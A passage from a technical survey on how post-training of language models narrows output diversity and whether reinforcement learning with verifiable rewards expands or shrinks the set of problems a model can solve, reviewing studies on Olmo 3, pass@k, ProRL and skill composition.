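*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far. It uses Olmo 3, a model family whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model from every stage. The Think, Instruct and RL-Zero models all derive from the same seven-billion-parameter base model. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, then trained on about 2.2 million answers from a wider mix of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, over 15 tasks, as a share of the base model's.

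| Route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

SFT on the output of two teachers removed most of the base model's variety, and a second round of SFT on broader data restored about two-fifths of the loss. This fits the earlier result that SFT moves a model's variety towards that of its training examples. DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct models than from the Think models, which had little left by then.

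The RL-Zero models changed less than Think and Instruct, so their figure does not prove that reinforcement learning leaves variety intact. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they were right 49% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In story writing, they kept practically all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons with it. Think and Instruct won more than 97% of theirs, but their effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. On these two tasks, the models that stayed varied hardly improved. This pattern is consistent with improvement reducing variety, but does not establish it, because the training routes also differ in their data and amount of training.

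On the same writing task, EAD, which is based on word counts, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The fine-tuned model wrote more similar stories in more varied wording. The base model's low EAD may partly come from repetition, since base models often get stuck repeating a phrase. The size of the loss also differs between measures based on the same embeddings. Over all 15 tasks, the average distance fell by about 63% between the base model and Think, while the effective number of answers fell by 47%, from 3.4 to 1.8.

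Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that most of the similarity was already present after SFT. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from models in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families. The prompts came from *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study in which models repeated themselves and gave much the same answers as one another. After SFT, the answers to most prompts had an average cosine similarity above 0.7, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only slightly. Prompts that drew more uniform answers after one stage tended to do so after the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

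On the Instruct models, Karouzos and colleagues had found a much larger effect of DPO. The tasks probably explain some of the disagreement, because that effect was largest on summarising and on reasoning about code, which the open-ended prompts do not test. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while Fortier and colleagues used 1.0.

### A base model beside its tuned version

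The simplest comparison is between a base model and its final fine-tuned version, leaving out the intermediate stages. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) compares Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in this way, using open-ended requests from real chat logs. The researchers drew ten answers to each request, grouped them by meaning with NoveltyBench's method, and scored them with a reward model.

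| Measure | Base model | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Groups among ten answers | 8.13 | 2.58 |
| Average reward | 1.28 | 7.62 |

Yang describes the base model as 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned model, and the tuned model as having 5.95 times the quality of the base model. The diversity ratio has a clear meaning, but it may be too low because ten answers can form at most ten groups, and the base model was already close to that limit.

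The second ratio means very little. A standard reward model learns only the differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged but lower the ratio from 5.95 to 1.56. The gap of 6.34 points does show that the tuned answers were much better on that reward model's scale, but it can't be compared directly with the loss of variety, which is measured in different units.

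Other comparisons also favor base models. West and Potts reported in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) that base models did better on tasks where a good output is hard to predict. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared continuations of Reddit discussions and found more variety in wording and meaning from the base model in every pair. However, continuing a forum thread is close to pretraining and unlike an assistant's job. The test supports using base models to simulate crowds of people, but it is weaker evidence about which model would offer a user more useful options.

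### Counting only the good answers

Suppose a base model gives ten different answers to a request, but only two are useful. Its fine-tuned version gives ten useful answers that fall into four kinds. The base model is more varied by ten to four if all answers count, but it trails by two to four if only useful ones do.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted in the second way, including only outputs that met a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models used a narrower range of words and sentence structures, but on this count they could score higher than both base models and SFT models. This count is more relevant to somebody who wants several good options from a fixed number of attempts. A model can also raise it by failing less often, so a higher count does not show that the good answers became more varied. In the notation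 of the second section, the count depends on both C, the success rate, and H(good), the spread among good answers.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring embedding distance first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable rules such as a word limit, 83% of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers, so the correct answers had themselves become more alike. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% remained, so more than half of the apparent narrowing came from the disappearance of wrong programs, a desirable change.

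Lake, Choi and Durrett found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) that a tuned model's longer answers tended to combine information spread over several of the base model's answers. Suppose a base model asked about the causes of the First World War names a different cause each time, and its tuned version lists all of them every time. Every measure in this section would show a collapse in variety, yet a user who asks once learns more from the tuned model. This can explain some of the loss on factual and advisory questions, but not the loss in fiction, because one story can't contain the others the model might have written.

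### Base models are not a neutral yardstick

All these studies treat the base model's variety as the most that fine-tuning could remove. But base models are already less varied than the text they were trained on. Wu and Farnia took short passages from the training data of OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three families of open models, and had each model continue the opening words. They then compared the variety of the continuations with that of the originals, using their version of conditional entropy. The table gives the effective number of outputs for openings of three to five tokens and continuations of two to four.

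| Model | Training text | Plain sampling | Nucleus sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 287 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 232 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 230 | 179 |

Plain sampling draws from the model's full distribution, so the gap of 8% to 12% in that column comes from the models, not the sampler. Nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, widens the gap. The gap narrows when the model is given a longer opening. For 64-token continuations, OLMo was 6% below its training text after an 8-token opening and 4% below after a 32-token one. Larger models also had a gap.

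The shortfall is too small, and the measure too different, to explain the losses in the Olmo 3 study. But it means a fine-tuned model's output can be less varied than human writing both because the base model's output already was and because fine-tuning narrowed it further. Matching the base model's variety would therefore not make it as varied as human writing.

Human writers are a more demanding standard. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) collected pairs of short stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have copied the other. They had ten language models write stories for the same 44 prompts. Judges saw a reference story and two others, and chose which of the two had the closer plot to the reference.

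When the reference story came from a model, human judges always found another story by the same model closer to it than a human story, and found a different model's story closer than a human one 91% of the time. Even when the reference was by a person, they usually found a model's story closer than a second person's, though only 11 of the 100 comparisons were of this kind. An automatic method applied to all the stories gave a similar result, choosing the other human's story 31% of the time when the reference was by a person.

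Human stories can be closer on average to a model's story than to each other, even if the model always writes the same story. Suppose human stories are scattered around a centre with variance σ², and models always write the story at the centre. The average squared distance between two human stories is then 2σ², while the average squared distance from a human story to the model's is σ². Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest much the same when they describe the strongest models as converging on an average narrative. In Hamilton and Mimno's study of Elias and the lighthouse, the same few names and settings similarly recurred.

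### A trade-off that appears only across training

If every gain in accuracy reduces variety by a fixed amount, models that gain more accuracy should lose more variety. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, provide data on this using the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, politics and morals. They had six models answer 31 of its questions in the role of particular respondents from 14 countries, before and after fine-tuning on other people's answers. Their alignment score measures how closely a model's answers match those of the people it imitates. Their diversity score measures how much its answers differ between people from different countries. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

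Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, and reduced its diversity. Before fine-tuning, diversity ranged from 17.5 to 31.2, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. Afterwards it was below 11 for every model, and one version of Gemma-2 scored 0.5. Most of the six models had already been instruction-tuned, so these losses came on top of any effect of that earlier tuning.

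The alignment score rewards some of this flattening. If 60% of a group give one answer and 40% another, a model that reproduces the split exactly will match a randomly chosen member 52% of the time, while one that always gives the majority answer will match 60% of the time. The fine-tuned models chose the most common human answer more often than people do. A score that compared whole distributions would have penalised them for it.

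Among the fine-tuned models, *Aligned but Flattened* found no significant correlation between alignment and diversity. With only six models in each group, an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. The changes in individual models are more informative. Gemma-2 lost 17 points of diversity and gained 2.2 in alignment, while Mistral lost 21 or 22 points and gained up to 11.9. If the two are related, the diversity lost per point of alignment gained differed several-fold between models trained on the same data.

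### Lost or only hidden

A fine-tuned model that always gives the same answer may have lost the others, or it may give them only in a different context. The two possibilities correspond to different terms in an identity. Let Z be the kind of document or speaker that a text could come from. For a given prompt, the entropy of the answer Y is

H(Y) = H(Y | Z) + I(Y; Z)

The second term is the mutual information between Y and Z, the part of the variety that comes from not knowing who is speaking. A base model with a bare prompt spreads its probability over many kinds of speaker, while an assistant model has only one. If fine-tuning only settled on the assistant as the speaker, it would remove the second term and leave the first unchanged. Prompting a base model to speak as an assistant should then make it as repetitive as the fine-tuned model.

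Fortier and colleagues gave the base model Llama 3.1 8B the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and sampled 100 continuations, which compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of the metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of metaphors from the base model OLMo 3 and 76% from the base model Qwen3 compared it to a thief. The effect was weaker for other topics. For nostalgia, the most common image appeared in 16% to 31% of answers.

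They also fine-tuned Llama on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The resulting model repeatedly used the same images for four of the five topics, although those images weren't in the data. Next they added one metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used the image that the model already used most, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. The model did not pick up metaphors that compared time to a sandwich or hope to ice cream.

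Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. The claim that it cannot introduce convergence is too strong, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. The experiments still make a good case that some of the uniformity of assistants is available in the base model and that fine-tuning brings it out, much as Jozdien's account of narrowing over possible worlds would predict. They don't show that pretraining on human text alone creates this uniformity. Recent pretraining data contains a great deal of chatbot output, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that this is why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others. A base model that produces phrases like "Sure! Happy to help." may be imitating earlier assistants, and its metaphors may come from them too.

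The reverse test is to start with a tuned model and see whether its variety can be restored. In one test of poems, verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, so at least that much was hidden rather than lost. Other changes to the prompt have restored less. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without their usual reasoning, to check whether that format was reducing variety. Variety hardly changed, while accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the tasks with checkable answers.

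Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and told it to write one as different from them as possible. Stories by the same model became somewhat less alike, but models' stories were still much more similar to one another than to human ones. The judging method records only which of two stories is more similar to a third, so it could miss an overall increase in variety that left those rankings unchanged.

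Raising the temperature is the most obvious remedy, since this single setting flattens the distribution. Thennal D K and Hatzel varied it from 0.2 to 1.0 on three stages of OLMo 3. As the temperature rose, the rate at which the automatic judge matched a story with another by the same model fell from 99% to 77% for the SFT model, but hardly changed for the DPO and reinforcement learning models. Sampling at 1.0 follows the model's own distribution, so the experiment shows that lower temperatures barely narrow these two models further, but it doesn't test whether higher ones would widen them. Janus tried 1.4 and 1.9, and Slocum and colleagues tried 1.4, but these trials produced stock answers or gibberish.

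Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they are good options that fine-tuning has suppressed or tokens that were never suitable, and there are vastly more of the latter. Suppose that fine-tuning leaves one token with almost all the probability, a good alternative with 0.1%, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens with one in a hundred million each, or 0.05% together. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales. The good alternative rises to only 0.5%, while the unsuitable tokens together rise to 83%.

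Less extreme temperatures mostly change the wording. Yang reports how well different methods balance quality and variety as their settings are adjusted. Each method gets one score for variety in wording and another for variety in meaning, both measured as the area under a curve. Changing the tuned model's temperature scored 0.269 for wording, almost as much as the 0.276 for Nudging, a method in which a base model writes most of the text and a tuned model occasionally supplies a token. For meaning, temperature scored 0.104 and Nudging 0.247.

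Several newer methods also use the base model for variety. Yang describes one that switches between the two models from word to word, for example using the base model where its next-word prediction is uncertain and the tuned model for punctuation and function words. It improved on the best existing method by 21%. In the "tandem" from *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, the base model writes several candidates and the tuned model chooses among them, which keeps nearly all of the base model's variety. These systems show that the final output can have both quality and variety, but they are not evidence that the tuned model has kept its variety, since the base model supplies it.

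In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), researchers trained a model further on creative writing, then added back part of the weight change that had turned the original base model into an assistant. The size of that part controlled the balance between diversity and quality. They then used reinforcement learning to reward differences in genre, tone, style and names as well as overall quality. The final model wrote significantly more varied stories than the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so further fine-tuning had widened its range.

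## Whether reinforcement learning shrinks the set of problems a model can solve

A story can be good in many ways, but a mathematics problem usually has one right final answer, so a model that always gives that answer has lost nothing a user would miss. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models right more often on the first attempt. Since April 2025, researchers have disputed whether it also makes them unable to solve some other problems that they used to solve once in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

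### How pass@k curves cross

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark score is an average over all the problems in the benchmark. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.02, and training raises that probability to 0.9 on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two.

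| Attempts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The base model overtakes the tuned one at 80 attempts. With 256 attempts, a model will almost certainly solve a problem whether its chance of success per attempt is 2% or 90%, but it has only a 2.5% chance of solving the problem if its chance per attempt is 0.01%. At large k, pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) therefore roughly measures how many problems a model has more than a tiny chance of solving per attempt.

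Any claim about what a model can solve has to specify the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. A real network gives every string some probability, so by this definition every model can solve every problem that has an answer short enough to write, unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens. In practice, researchers stop at a few hundred or a few thousand attempts.

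### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings like this in many real models. For mathematics, they mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with GRPO-trained versions of the same models. They used six benchmarks, from grade-school problems to the AIME 2024 contest, with k up to 128 on most and 1,024 on the two smallest benchmarks.

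The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in questions about images.

They also tracked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, while training it on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives its scores on 821 similar problems left out of training and on MATH500, an easier set.

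| Training steps | Pass@1, similar problems | Pass@256, similar problems | Pass@1, MATH500 | Pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain at one attempt came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later, so stopping early would have kept nearly all of the accuracy at both. Yue and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms, which uses GRPO figures from step 150, also shows little early loss. At 256 attempts, three of the six scored slightly above the base model on the similar problems, and all six scored above it on MATH500. Their claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones is therefore too strong for short runs.

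Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. On AIME 2024, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but these problems were not hard for it, since 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded.

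Yue and colleagues also make a weaker argument based on perplexity, the exponential of a text's average surprise per token. On two AIME problems, they found that the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more predictable solutions. But even at a perplexity of 1.2, which sounds low, a 1,000-token solution has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. Low perplexity means that a solution resembles what the base model usually writes, but it doesn't show how many attempts the base model would need to solve the problem.

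Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Sampling 32 answers per training problem instead of eight improved pass@k slightly, as one would expect if the model loses solutions that aren't sampled during training.

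Fine-tuning also does not always cause this loss. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k.

### Questions gained and lost

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that longer reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. Their method periodically resets the reference model in the KL penalty so that the policy can keep changing, and takes other measures to prevent entropy collapse.

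Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave the ProRL models a harder test in *The Invisible Leash*. Four of these researchers had also worked on ProRL. They posed 3,404 questions to each ProRL model and to the model it started from, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Each model had up to 8,192 attempts at a mathematics problem and up to 2,048 at any other question. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once. It also includes results for four other trained models and their starting models.

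| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but still solved at least 93% of the questions its starting model could. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may count as solved in one test and unsolved in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but not 163 against 36.

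How much a model seems to gain also depends on how many attempts the test allows. In a puzzle about colouring a graph with 20 vertices, ProRL succeeded on 88% of first attempts and its starting model on none. The starting model solved 41% of these puzzles within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096, so with more sampling, much of the apparent new ability disappears. On a puzzle called boxnet, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, with 49% solved against 35%. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL was ahead on the first attempt, with 28% against 4%, but behind after 1,024 attempts, with 30% against 40%.

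Wu and colleagues also had to reformat many of the starting model's puzzle answers before the checker would accept them, for example by adding spaces between digits. ProRL had been trained on such puzzles and mostly used the right format. Without these changes, some of what ProRL had learned about formatting would have looked like new reasoning ability.

Wu and colleagues' results are evidence against the proposal in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary (2025)* that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it again. In a 300-step run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the number of Olympiad benchmark questions the model could no longer solve grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at the end, while the number it could newly solve fell from 13 to five. The ProRL models, which had trained for much longer, also lost more questions than they gained.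 Their average entropy per token had risen from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of their final answers had halved, so more uncertain token choices did not keep the answers varied.

Another experiment compared SFT and DAPO on the same base model and dataset. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, DAPO solved 40.8% and SFT 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. SFT learned from worked solutions and DAPO didn't, which may explain why only SFT solved more problems than the base model at 256 attempts.

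### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

At large k, lucky guesses can also raise a model's pass@k score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve, on average, 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. A base model may also reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its final answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and had another language model check each solution several times. The base model caught up with enough attempts per problem when only the final answer counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead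 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model had no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics problems unlike its training data.

The 2025 contest is the better evidence because it took place after the base model's training data ended. But the judge was a model with eight billion parameters, and each problem was attempted a thousand times. A problem counts as solved if the judge accepts even one faulty solution.

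Yue and colleagues had read some of the solutions themselves. Among the hardest problems their base model solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and five of six AIME problems. For the trained model, the figures were 23 of 25 and four of six. These samples are small, and the models differ from the one Wen and colleagues tested, so both findings could be right.

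Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, so guessing can't explain the whole pattern. On contest mathematics, however, part of the base models' lead at large k probably comes from correct answers reached by unsound reasoning.

Wen and colleagues also proved that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common on the training problems if the sampled groups are large and sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Under this theorem, a model can still stop solving a few problems that it used to solve rarely, even if it reasons soundly more often on average.

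### What training can reinforce

RLVR is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just sampled. It learns as little from a group of answers that are all wrong as from a group that are all right. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts and samples eight answers at a time will need about 125,000 groups, on average, to produce its first correct answer.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning (2026)*, a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that algorithms of this kind make no progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answers. The survey takes this to mean that the base model's hidden abilities limit what RLVR can achieve. The proof settles the case of a problem trained in isolation, but a language model uses the same weights for every problem. To a first approximation, reinforcing an answer y′ to one problem x′ changes the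 probability of an answer y to another problem x by

change in log π(y | x) ≈ η × A × [∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′)]

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y′, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The term in square brackets is positive when the same change in the weights makes both answers more likely, as it might if both use the same technique. The probability of y can rise even if the model never samples y.

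Improving a model's success rate on each step can have a very large effect on problems with many steps. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, so a correct solution is unlikely to appear in training or in a test with 1,024 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the long problem about 12% of the time.

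The same spillover can make a model lose the ability to solve some problems. If one technique works on most of the training problems, reinforcing it may make the model use it everywhere, including on problems where only a rarer technique works. The training objective does not require this loss. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, pass@k could not fall at any k if training reached the tilted distribution on every problem. The crossings must therefore come from how training runs and generalises. Methods that favour rarer correct answers, such as UCPO and differential smoothing, raise pass@k.

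In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also separated the gain in accuracy from the loss in the range of problems the model can solve. They had the base model Qwen3-4B write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and substituted the token its trained version preferred wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
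|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Running both models at every step takes more computation per attempt, but the result shows that most of the gain in accuracy is possible without the full loss in the range of problems solved. Training had also done more than raise the probability of the base model's most probable answers. When Zhang and colleagues sharpened the base model's distribution by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling, accuracy on AIME was no better than when the model took its most likely token each time.

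### New combinations of old skills

If generalisation can bring new problems within a model's reach, this should be easiest to see in problems that combine skills the model already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up functions that transform strings of text, so that it could predict the output of each function separately. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another.

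The model learned to handle pairs of functions it had not seen together and chains of more than two. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Because the functions were invented, the model could not have seen their combinations in pretraining.

For a model to learn to combine skills, the training problems have to require it. Yuan and colleagues report that, in the same experiments, reinforcement learning on single functions improved those skills but did not teach the model to combine them. *OMEGA (2025)* reports a similar failure in mathematics. Models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases could not solve problems that needed both. OMEGA's training data left out every problem that used the two skills together,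 so its results agree with those of Yuan and colleagues, although it is sometimes cited against them.

*Select and Improve (2026)* adds another condition. Its problems were chains of short calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if earlier SFT had included some two-part chains. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes a tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible explanation is that a model with no practice at chaining almost never completes a longer chain, so there are almost no successes to reinforce.

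*Composition-RL (2026)* used more realistic mathematics problems, linking questions so that each one after the first required the previous answer. On chains of three questions, a model with four billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after training on these linked problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original questions. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. Because these are average accuracies, they show better generalisation but not that the starting models would have failed if given many attempts.

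Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar generalisation in Countdown, the arithmetic game. Trained models solved puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations that had not appeared in training, but remained unreliable on expressions nested deeply to the right.

### New shortcuts in a model whose every step can be checked

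Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe give the most detailed evidence that training can expand the set of problems a model can solve, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with known rules for replacing one string with another. One rule turns "ae" into "c", and another turns "bc" into "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular symbol and was rewarded only for reaching it.

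The model could not solve the harder problems one rule at a time within the limit of 256 tokens, so it needed valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts. After training with GRPO, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The model first became better at the individual rules. The shortcuts appeared only after thousands of updates, when it began to merge rules and reuse the results. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain. But the token limit makes the gain look larger, since the pretrained model might have solved some of the problems one rule at a time if allowed longer answers.

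SFT on the model's own successful answers improved faster at first but then levelled off. It trains the model to copy every step of a successful answer, including invalid ones. GRPO also uses the failures, so a step becomes more likely if it appears in a larger share of a problem's successful answers than of its failed ones. If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, GRPO discourages it, while SFT on the successes reinforces it.

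The shortcuts emerged only if the model had learned from its pretraining data to organise individual rules into sequences that simplify a string. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar gain when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could solve problems that the original had rarely solved in 1,024.

### Help with the first success

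When a model never solves a problem, training it on a few worked solutions can help reinforcement learning make progress. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it rarely solved and ten just beyond that limit, and then continued training with GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times.

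Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, RLVR with a few teacher solutions raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can expand the set of problems a model can solve, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model could not find. But very few were needed, which suggests that the lack of a first correct solution had been a large part of the obstacle.

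### Agents that search for information

An agent that can use tools gets new information during an attempt, so which problems it can solve depends on how well it uses that information. Zhai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search a small set of documents, and gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the model solved five after reinforcement learning that it had not solved before, and failed one that it had. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, which were not part of the training, it solved three new problems and failed three it had previously solved.

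Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands the set of problems an agent can solve. Five gains against one loss is weak evidence for this, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Their comparison with SFT on the same 200 training problems is stronger evidence. On the dependent searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the SFT model never solved, and the SFT model solved one that the reinforcement learning model never solved.

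*KARL (2026)*, a study of another search agent, reports that the trained model did better in two attempts than its base model did in 16, and presents this as evidence that the model learned something beyond what the base model knew. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that. In the example with ten problems, the tuned model does better in one attempt than the base model does in 16, even though it can solve no new problems and can no longer solve two that the base model can.

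### Proofs of open problems

Fine-tuned systems have also solved problems that no person had solved. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a Lean version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The models could not have copied these proofs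 from their pretraining data, and the computer checks rule out a lucky guess or a gap in the reasoning.

These proofs do not show how much of the ability came from fine-tuning. To find out, developers would have to test the base models with the same tools, human guidance and amount of computation. No published comparison of this kind appears to exist for any of these systems.

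## What training on one task costs on others

A language model's probabilities sum to one separately for each prompt. Making the right answer to an algebra problem more likely must make other answers to that problem less likely, but it need not change the probabilities of answers to a request for a poem. A model with a separate table of probabilities for every prompt could put all its probability on one answer to each algebra problem and keep the base model's distribution for poetry. The entropy ceiling and the floor on KL divergence apply to one prompt at a time, so neither implies a loss on any other prompt.

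A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that makes one answer more likely usually alters other answers too. If training on a new task makes the model worse at things it could do before, researchers call the loss forgetting.

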